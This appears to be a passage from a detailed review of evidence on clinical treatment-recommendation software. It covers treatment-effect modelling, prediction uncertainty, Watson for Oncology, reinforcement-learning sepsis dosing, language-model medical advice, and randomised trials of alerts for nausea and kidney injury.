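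*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) describes a reanalysis of two trials in which prostate surgery reduced the rate of death from prostate cancer by about the same proportion at every level of risk. For the quarter of today's patients at lowest risk, surgery would lower the chance of dying from prostate cancer by about 0.2 percentage points over 15 years, while men at higher risk had much more to gain.

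Doctors often assume that a treatment reduces risk by the same proportion in every patient. For example, they give statins to people with a high score on a heart-risk calculator. Kent and colleagues observe that this method can work without any data on how the effect varies. But they call the assumption strong and say researchers should check it in randomised data, because the causes of the outcome and the rate of side effects may both change as risk rises. Sadatsafavi, Hoogland and colleagues (2026) write in *Non-parametric assessment of the calibration of individualized treatment effects* that evidence that high-risk patients benefit more is often lacking.

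Many statistical models hold the odds ratio constant instead of the relative reduction. An odds ratio of 0.75 lowers a 15% risk by about 3 percentage points and a 40% risk by about 7, much as a 20% relative reduction would. But it lowers a 90% risk by only about 3 points, while a 20% relative reduction would lower it by 18. Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials*, work through the example of a treatment that halves everyone's risk. A model with a constant odds ratio wrongly predicts that this treatment helps people at medium risk most and those at the highest risk very little.

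### The PATH statement's two approaches

A trial's main result is an average over everyone who enrolled. Researchers usually check whether the effect varies between patients by comparing subgroups one at a time, such as men with women or old with young. This produces many false alarms and misses real differences, and each patient belongs to many subgroups at once. Kent, Paulus and colleagues (2020) wrote the PATH statement with a panel of 16 experts to recommend better methods, and it describes two.

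Risk modelling starts with a model that predicts the outcome without regard to treatment. Researchers use it to give each trial participant a risk score S, and then examine how the treatment effect varies with the score. In a common form, with T equal to 1 for treated patients and 0 for the rest, they fit

log-odds of the outcome = α + βT + γS + δST.

The coefficient δ shows whether the relative effect changes with risk. If δ is zero, the odds ratio is constant.

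Effect modelling skips the score and lets each patient characteristic alter the effect of treatment directly:

log-odds of the outcome = α + βT + γ₁X₁ + … + γₚXₚ + δ₁X₁T + … + δₚXₚT.

With ten characteristics, there are ten δs to estimate instead of one. Estimating them separately can reveal patterns that a risk score hides. Suppose a gene determines whether the body can activate drug C but doesn't affect the cancer. Women with and without the gene have the same risk score, so risk modelling predicts the same benefit for both. But each additional δ increases the chance of mistaking noise for a finding.

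Kent and colleagues recommend risk modelling mainly for treatments that work on average, and they prefer a risk model from outside the trial. Researchers who have to build one from the trial's own data should use both arms. A model fitted only to the untreated patients also fits chance variation in their outcomes, which can make the treatment seem to help patients rated as high-risk more than it does. Kent and colleagues also want results reported in absolute terms, with serious harms reported at each level of risk.

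A small fixed harm can outweigh a treatment's benefit in low-risk patients. In an illustration from Kent and colleagues, a treatment has an odds ratio of 0.75 but harms 1% of patients, and the trial is positive because the average risk is about 7%. On those figures, including the harm, treatment lowers a 20% risk to about 17% but raises a 1% risk to nearly 2%. The break-even point is a starting risk of around 4%.

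In RITA-3, a trial of 1,810 patients with acute coronary syndrome, the benefit of early invasive treatment seems to have depended on the patient's risk. Early invasive treatment was better overall than a more conservative approach. But when researchers divided the patients by risk, the half at lower risk had gained nothing, while the eighth at highest risk had gained a great deal.

### How reliable the two approaches have proved

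Selby and colleagues reviewed 65 reports that cited the PATH statement and analysed 162 trials. They rated each claim that a treatment effect varied between patients, using criteria adapted from a standard credibility checklist.

| | Risk modelling | Effect modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses | 31 | 41 |
| Claimed that the effect varied | 23 | 31 |
| Credible claims | 20 (87%) | 10 (32%) |

The gap partly reflects the criteria, which favour analyses that test few factors, each supported by earlier evidence. Risk modelling does this by design. Two of the reviewers also disclose that they helped produce the PATH statement. Still, nine of the ten credible effect models had passed a test on separate patients, while most of the other effect models had never been tested that way.

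Effect models built with machine learning have also contradicted one another. One analysis of a trial of two anticoagulants reported that three patient characteristics changed which drug worked better. Another team ran four algorithms on the same trial and found no such variation. In another case, researchers got a different answer after changing only the random number that started the algorithm. A developer who offers an effect model without outside validation is asking a hospital to trust a method that has often given inconsistent results.

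The review also tests the assumption that relative effects are constant. Of the 23 risk-modelling analyses claimed to show variation in benefit, 13 showed it only in absolute terms, as the proportional rule implies. In the other ten, the relative effect seemed to vary too, and not always in favour of the sickest patients. Implanted defibrillators mainly helped heart failure patients in the third and fourth quintiles of risk. Vitamin A injections helped the half of very premature infants at lower risk of lung disease or death, but showed no sign of benefit in the highest-risk quarter. Full-dose heparin for Covid-19 appeared to help the 60% of patients at lowest risk and to harm the 30% at highest risk. Cases like Group A therefore occur in practice. Selby and colleagues suggest that some very ill patients have damage that treatment can no longer reverse.

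Philipona and colleagues compared the approaches on simulated trials, where the true effects are known. With 500 participants, risk modelling did better in most scenarios and no worse in the rest. With 2,000, it still usually did better. With 5,000, effect modelling did better in about half the scenarios and risk modelling in about a quarter, though the differences were mostly small. Effect modelling did best in large trials where some characteristic, like the gene in the example above, changed the treatment's effect but not the risk. The simulation covered only logistic regression, and with 500 participants both approaches tended to underestimate the benefit for people at high risk.

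Most clinical trials have fewer than 500 participants, so a developer with one trial of typical size for drug A should probably start with risk modelling and treat any finer distinctions as guesses. A developer with no trial can apply the same method to health records, as *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* does for blood-pressure drugs, but this adjusts only for recorded differences between patients.

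### Checking the predicted benefit itself

Suppose the developer now has a model that predicts a benefit for each woman. Ordinary calibration tests only the predicted risks. Treatment-effect calibration tests whether patients with a predicted benefit of five percentage points benefit by five points on average. A model can pass one test and fail the other. For example, if it predicted a risk of 27% without drug A and 22% with it, but the true risks were 22% and 17%, both predictions would be five points too high, while the predicted benefit of five points would be correct.

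Checking a predicted benefit is harder than counting relapses, because nobody can observe the benefit in a single patient. In a trial, a researcher can group participants with similar predicted benefits and compare those who received the drug with those who did not.

Checking a predicted treatment benefit takes many patients. Suppose a trial includes 1,000 women with a predicted benefit of five percentage points, half of them on drug A. If the prediction is right, about 110 of the untreated women and 85 of the treated women will relapse. The 95% confidence interval around that difference runs from roughly zero to ten points, so the trial could hardly distinguish a useful drug from a useless one in this group. Data from the same 1,000 women would be enough to estimate a 20% risk to within about 2.5 points.

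The result can also depend on how the researcher draws the groups. Sadatsafavi and colleagues propose a method that needs no groups. They sort participants by predicted benefit and keep a running total of the prediction errors, which drifts away from zero if the model is miscalibrated. This gives a formal test for yes-or-no outcomes in randomised trials, which they believe is the first of its kind. A miscalibrated model can still pass if the trial is small, so a buyer should ask for the trial's size along with the result.

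### The same patient under 59,400 models

Calibration concerns groups, but *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, by Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), examines how much one patient's estimate depends on choices she never sees. Their example was the decision whether to refer a woman with an ovarian tumour for specialised cancer surgery, using a 10% risk of malignancy as the threshold. They built models in 594 ways, varying the statistical method, the tumour measurement, the handling of missing data and the hospital that supplied the patients. They repeated each with 100 different samples and applied the resulting 59,400 models to the same 100 women.

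On average, the models were excellent at telling malignant tumours from benign ones, scoring 0.92 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, but different models gave widely different risk estimates for the same patient.

| With 10,000 patients in each training sample | Only the sample varies | Everything varies |
|---|---|---|
| Average width of the range holding 95% of a woman's estimates | 4 points | 39 points |
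| Average share of models on the minority side of the threshold | 1% | 11% |

For one woman the range was 99 points wide. Larger samples barely helped. The share of models on the minority side was 12% with 400 patients instead of 10,000. A confidence interval shown beside a risk usually reflects only the middle column, so it can look reassuringly narrow while leaving out most of the uncertainty.

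The study concerned diagnosis, and more than a third of the tumours were malignant. Rarer outcomes would give narrower ranges. The larger training samples were also synthetic, although they imitated real patients. However, every model used the same six inputs, and the researchers think they probably understated the problem.

If software recommends drug A when the predicted benefit is above four points, it will recommend the drug to a woman whose predicted benefit is five. An equally credible model might predict a benefit of three points for her, which would lead to no recommendation. If her true benefit is close to four, the disagreement hardly matters, because benefit and harm nearly balance there and either choice is reasonable. But her true benefit may be zero or ten, where the wrong choice would matter much more, and the recommendation "add drug A" doesn't distinguish between these cases.

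Barreñada and colleagues still see a role for such models, which they want to "inform, not dictate" care. A model can improve decisions across a population even when its estimate for each person is uncertain. For a tool that recommends treatment, this favours a middle band like Cambridge's, in which the software shows its estimates and the woman and her oncologist decide. A developer could also have the software give no estimate when it has data on too few similar patients.

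### Evidence to ask for, version by version

A later version can require less than an earlier one. Version 3 requires less than version 2 because an unranked list can be based on ordinary trials and guidelines, without any prediction of this patient's benefit. The hospital with the 15% protocol should use the row for version 5.

| Version | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| 1. Risk under usual care | Calibration and discrimination in recent patients like the clinic's own; a record of which treatments the past patients received; a warning against reading the figure as the risk without treatment |
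| 2. Risk under each treatment | Randomised comparisons, or a case for each of the four conditions if the data come from records; calibration of the predicted benefit in separate patients; a range that reflects more than sample size |
| 3. Unranked list of options | Proof that each option helps such patients on average; a check for reasonable options left out; the harms of each |
| 4. Ranked list | Comparisons of both benefit and harm between the options; the weights behind the order; a test of whether the order survives other reasonable weights and models |
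| 5. Single recommendation | Everything for version 2; the threshold, the weight it implies and the name of whoever chose it; the share of patients whose advice changes under another reasonable model; a plan for patients near the threshold |
| 6. Order placed without review | Everything for version 5; a way to obtain the patient's own weighting before the order goes out; proof that the software recognises patients it should not handle; a prospective test of the whole process, including any treatment policy that the software learned for itself |

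## Judging systems that choose the treatment themselves

Two programs may both recommend that an oncologist add drug A, one because a guideline committee recommends the drug and the other because an algorithm found a pattern in old hospital records. A buyer needs different proof from each developer. Most software that recommends treatment bases its recommendations on one or more of five sources.

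| Source of the advice | What to ask for | What nobody can fully check |
|---|---|---|
| Coded guidelines | The guideline and its date; who turned it into rules; what the software does with patients the rules do not fit | Whether the guideline suits patients unlike those in its trials |
| Expert judgement | The experts' number and financial ties; the cases they worked from; how they settled disagreements; how patients fared on the advice | Reasons the experts never wrote down |
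| Trial-based effect models | Calibration of the predicted benefit in separate patients; the harms at each level of benefit | The drug's effect on the one patient in the clinic |
| Policies learned from patient records | What counted as success; how many past patients received the treatment the software advises; results under other reasonable designs; a prospective trial | Whether the records omit something that affected both treatment and outcome |
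| Language models | The exact version, instructions and reference sources; the rate of severe errors, including omissions, on cases like the clinic's own | The answer to every question a user might ask |

Coded guidelines are the easiest to inspect, because a pharmacist can compare each rule with the published text, but they go out of date, as the original cut-offs for Oncotype DX did. Trial-based effect models, such as the one behind Artera's hormone therapy result, are built on data from patients whose treatment was randomised, so a buyer can concentrate on whether the predicted benefit also occurs in other patients. The remaining three sources are harder to judge.

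### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology advised doctors on cancer treatment by sorting each patient's options into "Recommended", "For consideration" and "Not recommended" (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019, *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*).

IBM's engineers trained the Watson software with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. The medical news site STAT later obtained internal IBM slides about the training. According to its article *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018), the trainers used a small number of hypothetical patients, called "synthetic" cases, and based the advice for each type of cancer on the expertise of a few specialists. IBM's medical specialists and customers found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment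 recommendations".

IBM told Fortune (2018) that this was "not an accurate or timely representation", and Fortune reported that no patients were harmed. According to Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering believed the unsafe examples came from system testing, not from advice for actual patients. The hospital added that it had originally used real patients' data.

Hypothetical cases are useful in training because they can cover combinations of disease and history that a hospital seldom sees. But hypothetical patients have no real outcomes, so the software could learn from them only which treatment the specialists preferred, not whether patients did well on it.

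### Why agreement with doctors was weak evidence

Many researchers tested Watson by measuring concordance, the share of patients for whom its advice matched the choice of a hospital's cancer team. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine such studies with 2,463 patients, and counted a match if Watson listed the team's choice as either "Recommended" or "For consideration".

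Agreement was often high, but it varied with the country and the cancer. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* lists 96.4% agreement for lung cancer and 81% for colon cancer in India, and 56% for past cases of cervical cancer in Thailand. *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy* found 91% agreement across 250 patients at a hospital in Shanghai, but 72% for stage II rectal cancer.

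Counting two categories as a match makes agreement easier to reach. Suppose the breast cancer tool put drug A under "Recommended" and drug B under "For consideration" for every woman. In a hospital that always prescribes one of the two, the tool would score 100% without using any patient's data. The definition of a match also mattered for the Lung Cancer Assistant, a program whose main version used coded guidelines. According to *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, that version agreed with the recorded treatment in 57% of cases, or 79% if partial matches counted.

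The same review includes a machine-learning model built to predict what breast cancer specialists would decide. By one way of counting, the model identified 93% of the patients for whom the specialists recommended chemotherapy and 89% of the others. The European ESMO guideline matched the specialists for only 55% and 78% of these groups, respectively. The model agreed with the specialists more often because it was trained to predict their decisions, so the comparison cannot show whether the specialists or the guideline served patients better.

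When Watson and the doctors agreed, its advice changed nothing. Any benefit had to come from the cases where they disagreed, but those cases lower the software's score in a concordance study. Some disagreements had little to do with medical merit. Cost was the main reason for them in one Chinese review, and regional guidelines often explained them in Thailand. To find out whether Watson helped, researchers would have had to compare survival and side effects between patients whose doctors had its advice and patients whose doctors did not, preferably by assigning the advice at random.

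*Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) examined both concordance and prognosis in gastric cancer patients, but it used past records. Doctors may depart from standard treatment because a patient is frail or cannot pay for it, and such patients would probably do worse whatever the software advised.

### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

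*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, by Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, introduced the AI Clinician in 2018. The only evidence for this system also came from past records. Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels to raise blood pressure, but they do not know the best doses for each patient.

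The AI Clinician used reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm searches for the decisions that earn the highest total reward over time. The researchers built it in six steps:

1. They took the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at a Boston hospital. For each patient they extracted 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, and divided up to 72 hours of care into four-hour steps.
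2. A clustering algorithm sorted the patients' condition at each step into 750 groups with similar measurements, called states.
3. The researchers divided the doses of fluid into five levels, from none to high, and did the same for vasopressors. This gave 5 × 5 = 25 possible actions at each step.
4. They counted how often patients in a given state who received a given action moved to each other state. They left out moves that occurred fewer than five times.
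5. They set the reward at +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if the patient had died.
6. The algorithm worked out which action in each state led to the highest expected reward. The resulting list of 750 actions is called a policy.

In the last step, the value of action a in state s is

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′|s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)],

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′. T is the probability of moving there, R is any reward on arrival, and the last term is the value of the best action available from then on. The factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.

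Trying an untested policy on patients would have been dangerous, so the researchers estimated its value from what doctors had already done. They used weighted importance sampling, which gives each past patient a weight. For each step of a patient's treatment, the method divides the probability that the policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that doctors would choose it. It multiplies these ratios to get the patient's weight, so the estimate depends mostly on patients whose doctors happened to act as the policy advises.

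The researchers assigned a 99% probability to the action the policy recommended and split the remaining 1% among the other 24 actions. If they split it equally, one treatment decision that differs from the recommendation cuts a patient's statistical weight more than 2,000-fold, compared with a matching decision that doctors were equally likely to make.

### What the records seemed to show

Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of the model, kept the one with the best cautious estimate, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. On the scale from −100 to +100, the median estimate was 84.5 for the AI policy and 56.9 for the doctors. The policy would have given less fluid than the doctors did, and would have given vasopressors 30% of the time rather than 17%. Death rates were lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones.

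A rough calculation converts the claimed reward into a death rate. If a share m of patients die, the average reward before discounting is 100 − 200m, so a value of 84.5 implies that fewer than 8% would die. Discounting lowers the implied figure further. In fact, 16.4% of the patients in those units died in hospital. Adjusting two existing treatments would therefore have to more than halve deaths from sepsis, although the researchers themselves wrote that every attempt to reduce them with a new treatment had failed over the previous 10 to 15 years. It is more likely that the estimate was too high.

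#### Hidden confounding

Sicker patients receive more aggressive treatment and also die more often. If the records do not fully capture how sick they were, the treatment can look harmful when it helps. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, point out that no statistical test can confirm that the data include every factor that affects both treatment and survival. Their paper appeared before the AI Clinician paper, and the two have three authors in common.

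Researchers applied a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to 19,275 sepsis patients from the same Boston database. It tended to recommend minimal treatment for the very sickest. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm's estimates favored minimal treatment, which doctors had almost never tried on them. The pneumonia model made a related mistake when it rated asthma as protective.

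Komorowski and colleagues guarded against this by limiting the AI Clinician to actions that doctors took fairly often. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), they report that more than 5% of patients had received the recommended action in 513 of the 750 states. In the other 237, the advice was based on the outcomes of at most 5% of patients.

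#### Few comparable patients

Stays in the Boston data averaged about 14 steps. If doctors had a 50% chance of matching the policy at each step, only about one patient in 16,000 would have treatment that matched it throughout. Real matches are less random, because the care of a patient who needs little treatment can match a policy of little treatment for days. The evaluation can therefore rely on the healthier patients.

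Jeter and colleagues found that this method usually scored a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the method judges such a policy only on the healthiest patients. They argued that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's score, because that system recommends more vasopressor than doctors give. Their reply explains the odd result, but it also confirms that the method can rate a dangerous policy above ordinary care.

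Small technical choices also changed the results. Gottesman and colleagues repeated their clustering four times with different random starting points, and the new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. Their learned policy seemed better than the doctors under one evaluation method, but not under another that relied less on a model of the patients.

#### Reward design

Jeter's group also wanted the software to pursue short-term goals, such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues answered that randomised trials had found no difference in deaths between blood pressure targets, and that treating patients to improve such numbers can shorten their lives. That is a good reason to reward survival, but a reward of +100 for every survivor scores a patient who goes home well the same as one who needs dialysis for life. A single reward at the end of some 14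 decisions also gives the algorithm little information about which decisions helped.

Researchers can use simulated patients to compare such estimates with the truth. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status from the algorithm. When they ran the learned policy on new simulated patients, its reward was much lower than the estimate from the records.

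#### Tests in hospitals

In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to set doses directly. According to the Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1*, the next step was a shadow deployment in two English hospital trusts. Off-duty doctors reviewed the software's advice.

Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2* describes a further study that would test whether the software can work at the bedside in four busy intensive-care units, with an estimated 64 participants, including both doctors and patients. In February 2026 a trial registry still listed the study as not yet enrolling. Imperial plans a later randomised trial to test whether patients do better.

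### When to start vasopressin

Patients in septic shock usually receive the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors disagree about when to add a second drug, vasopressin. *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) addresses this narrower question. The researchers used reinforcement learning to derive a rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. Each hour, the software decided only whether to start vasopressin. The researchers then tested the rule on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals.

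The rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of those patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine, a median of 0.20 rather than 0.37 micrograms per kilogram per minute. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower after adjustment for recorded differences. That result weakened when the researchers changed the analysis.

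| Analysis | Odds ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
| Hospital and unit characteristics added, in one health system | 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01) |
| Later rewards discounted more heavily | 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11) |
| Two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | Not statistically significant |
| Equal weight for each part of the reward | Not statistically significant |

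Hidden confounding is also a problem. The researchers calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole result if it was linked to both following the rule and dying, with a risk ratio of about 1.46 for each. The records did not show the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) add antibiotics to the list of missing factors in *ABC'S of AI*. One of these factors, or several together, could easily have had an effect of that size.

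Murray and colleagues also question the reward. It subtracted 20 points for a death but added one point for each reduction in the norepinephrine dose. Over a stay of up to 120 hours, 20 such reductions would roughly cancel out a death. They suggest repeating the analysis with a penalty for death that small rewards cannot outweigh.

Murray and colleagues also criticise the comparison with simpler rules. One rule started vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose rose above 0.7 micrograms, although some doctors start it at 0.25 to 0.5. Beating a rule that starts the drug so late does not show that a hospital needs software. Earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs had found little or no effect on deaths (relative risk 0.95, with a confidence interval from 0.87 to 1.04), so they advise caution about a benefit this large. They still think better timing may help some patients.

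Kalimouttou and colleagues say the rule needs randomised trials before bedside use. A critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* said the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

The randomised trial VASSPR tests when to start vasopressin, but not the software. As described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, the trial compares starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine with waiting until it reaches 0.4. If the lower threshold saves lives, hospitals could adopt it as a one-line protocol, and a developer would then have to show that software does better than that protocol.

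### Treatment advice from language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from huge collections of text, so a user usually cannot trace their advice to a particular guideline, expert or trial. Some clinical products reduce this problem by first searching medical articles and guidelines, then basing the answer on what they find.

These models score very highly on tests of medical knowledge and difficult diagnoses, but those tests do not measure how well they choose treatments. A model that correctly identifies a urinary infection still has to pick the drug, the dose and the length of the course. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues therefore built a test of what models advise doctors to do (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) and updated the study in 2026 with newer models.

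The study used 100 cases based on questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists in ten fields. Each case had a list of actions a doctor might plausibly take, including tests, drugs, referrals and advice to the patient. There were 4,249 actions in all. Three doctors independently rated each action from 1 to 9 according to whether its benefits outweighed its harms. A model made an error of commission if it recommended a harmful action, and an error of omission if it left out an appropriate one. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors had given the action the most extreme rating.

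Wu and colleagues compared 20 language models and four clinical products that search medical sources. The share of cases with an error that could cause severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6% across systems, and the clinical products had the lowest rates. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than inaction, though that is a low standard for medical advice.

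More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. This weakens the usual safeguard of having a doctor check the output, because it is harder to notice a missing drug than to question a wrong one on the screen. The models also made errors of commission. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab. An older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, advised giving the next infusion slowly, with drugs to prevent another reaction. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling it and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist, and its answer was graded as error-free.

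The percentages do not measure injuries to real patients. They include missing tests and counselling as well as missing treatments, so they do not show how often the choice of treatment alone was dangerous. The automated grader, a language model, was strict and often marked an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Requiring all three doctors to agree on severity, however, would tend to lower the rates. Most of the cases were puzzling outpatient problems, and models might do better or worse on routine care or in a hospital ward.

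*No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that in an earlier study by Draelos and colleagues, 5% to 13% of four chatbots' answers to 222 questions from patients were unsafe. The chatbots included GPT-4o and Llama 3, which newer models have long since surpassed, and patients' questions usually contain less clinical detail than doctors' questions.

Having a second model check the first can reduce errors, but Wu and colleagues found that this worked only when a strong model did the final review. Combining models from different companies helped more than having a model review its own work, presumably because they make different mistakes.

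A hospital can run a smaller version of this test on its own past consultations. Its specialists should write down what a complete answer must contain before they see any output, or they may miss the same things the output omits. They should also run each case through the model several times with irrelevant details changed. When Wu and colleagues did this with 1,000 variants of their cases, every model's performance fell, even though the correct advice was unchanged.

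## Measuring what recommendations do to clinicians and patients

The breast cancer tool may correctly identify the women drug A would help and still not benefit them, because their oncologists may already prescribe the drug or may ignore the advice. To find out what the recommendation itself adds, researchers have to compare what happens when oncologists see the risk estimate and the recommendation with what happens when they see only the estimate.

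### The two nausea studies

Two Utrecht studies on nausea and vomiting after surgery come closest to that comparison. In the first, from March 2006 to December 2007, researchers randomly assigned 79 anaesthetists, who treated 12,032 patients, either to see each patient's predicted risk on screen during the operation or to work as usual. Those who saw the risks gave preventive drugs twice as often as their colleagues and directed them more towards high-risk patients. Yet 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting within 24 hours, compared with 43% of their colleagues' patients.

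The trial was large enough to make this a fairly firm negative result. The researchers had planned it to detect a fall of ten percentage points, and the confidence interval rules out a fall of more than about three and a half. They did not actively look for side effects, so nobody knows what harm the extra drugs did.

*Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) reports a different result for the second study, which added a recommendation.

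| | Risk only | Risk plus recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Anaesthetists randomly assigned | Comparison of periods before and after |
| Patients | 12,032, including outpatients | 1,483 inpatients |
| Preventive drugs, compared with usual care | Rate ratio 2.0 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 2.4) | 0.5 more per patient among those at greater risk (0.4 to 0.6) |
| Odds ratio for nausea or vomiting | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.10) | 0.60 (0.43 to 0.83) |

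Among high-risk patients in the second study, the odds ratio was even lower, at 0.45. The recommendation may not account for the whole difference between the columns, because several other things changed between the studies. According to *Evaluating the impact of prediction models*, 34 of the 42 senior anaesthetists in the second study had also been in the first and had received its results. They knew that their department's patients were still being sick, and might have prescribed more drugs even without advice on the screen.

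The recommendation in the second study also gave anaesthetists new information: how many drugs to give a patient at a given risk. In the first study, they attended training sessions on the model and the drugs, but nobody specified a number. Most stopped at two, even for high-risk patients who may have needed more. A printed card with the same rule might have worked as well, in which case the benefit came from the treatment policy rather than from showing advice on a screen.

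The effect also seems a little too large. In earlier trials, each preventive drug lowered the risk of nausea by roughly 30%. If 43% of patients would otherwise have been sick, giving an average of half a drug more per patient should reduce that to about 36%, but the odds ratio of 0.60 implies about 31%. The confidence interval easily includes both figures, so chance could explain the difference, but so could some other improvement in care between the two periods.

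The Utrecht researchers think the recommendation probably caused the improvement, because prescribing and nausea both changed most in the patients at highest risk. This is good evidence against a general drift in care, but weaker evidence against the possibility that anaesthetists had learned from the first trial, since they would also have applied that lesson mainly to high-risk patients.

Interviews from the end of the first trial help explain why showing only a percentage had so little effect. For *Barriers and facilitators perceived by physicians when using prediction models in practice* (2016), Kappen, van Loon and colleagues interviewed eight of the anaesthetists and then surveyed all 57 whose patients were included in the analysis. Many regarded nausea as a minor side effect. One senior anaesthetist who had not seen the predictions guessed that perhaps one patient in ten suffered from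 it. The anaesthetists mostly chose the drugs by intuition, and even those who said they used the predicted risk could not explain how. They also had to weigh each drug's benefits against its side effects without help from the model.

The interviewees who had used the risk estimates expected that they would usually follow a recommendation if the software gave one. Those who had not seen the estimates thought a recommendation would add little. If a hospital asks its doctors which version they want before they have used the software, their answer may therefore differ from the one they would give after a year of using it.

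### Advice that changed care but not outcomes

Preventive drugs work against nausea, so prescribing more of them can reduce it. Doctors have no comparably proven treatment for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that is common in hospital patients and often goes unrecorded. Trials of kidney alerts show the effects of software that prompts doctors to act when they have no such treatment.

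In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 6,030 patients at six American hospitals to an alert or usual care. The alert appeared when a clinician who could write orders opened the patient's record. It identified the injury and linked to a form for ordering tests, but did not recommend a treatment. Doctors ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% of patients in the alert group and 34.8% in the usual-care group, and recorded the diagnosis more often in the alert group. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had worsening kidney injury, started dialysis or died.

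The result was more worrying at the two non-teaching hospitals, where 15.6% of patients in the alert group died, compared with 8.6% in the usual-care group. This difference could well be due to chance. The two hospitals supplied only 765 of the patients, and although the researchers had planned to compare hospitals, they grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the data. The measured changes in care also did not seem to explain the difference. The review boards had let the trial proceed without patients' consent partly because an alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare. After this result, hospitals should not assume that about software that only informs.

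Two trials tested more specific advice. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested alerts about particular drugs in 5,060 patients with kidney injury. Doctors stopped more of the drugs, but patients' outcomes did not differ significantly. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested an alert combined with a bundle of recommended care in 2,208 adults in China. Doctors did more for these patients, but outcomes were again no better.

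The most specific advice came from a doctor and a pharmacist in the trial that Aklilu, Menez and colleagues reported in *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*. For each of the 4,003 patients, the doctor and pharmacist wrote a note within an hour of the injury's detection, with personal recommendations on tests, fluids, drugs and blood chemistry. The researchers then randomly assigned whether the treating doctors would see the note. The kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 19.8% of the group whose doctors saw the note and 18.4% of the other group.

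The team also wrote notes that nobody received, so it could measure how much the advice changed what doctors did. Doctors carried out 33.8% of the recommendations they saw and 24.3% of those they never saw, so they would have taken most of the apparently compliant actions anyway. At about 3.6 recommendations per patient, sending the note led to roughly one additional action for every three patients, which is probably too few to save many lives even if the advice was excellent.

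All this advice may have come too late, after the kidneys were already damaged. Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) tested earlier advice in *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, using a machine-learning risk score to find patients before an injury appeared in blood tests. They randomly assigned 180 of these patients to usual care or to an early visit from a kidney specialist, who made structured recommendations. Kidney function over the next week did not differ significantly between the groups, and 42% of the early-visit group developed a kidney injury, compared with 36% of the usual-care group. The treating doctors were also less likely to follow recommendations from the early visits than from ordinary consultations in the usual-care group, perhaps because the patients did not yet look ill. The trial was small and could have missed a moderate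 benefit. The researchers had also set the score's cut-off low, partly to make recruitment easier, so the visits went to many people who were never going to have a kidney injury.

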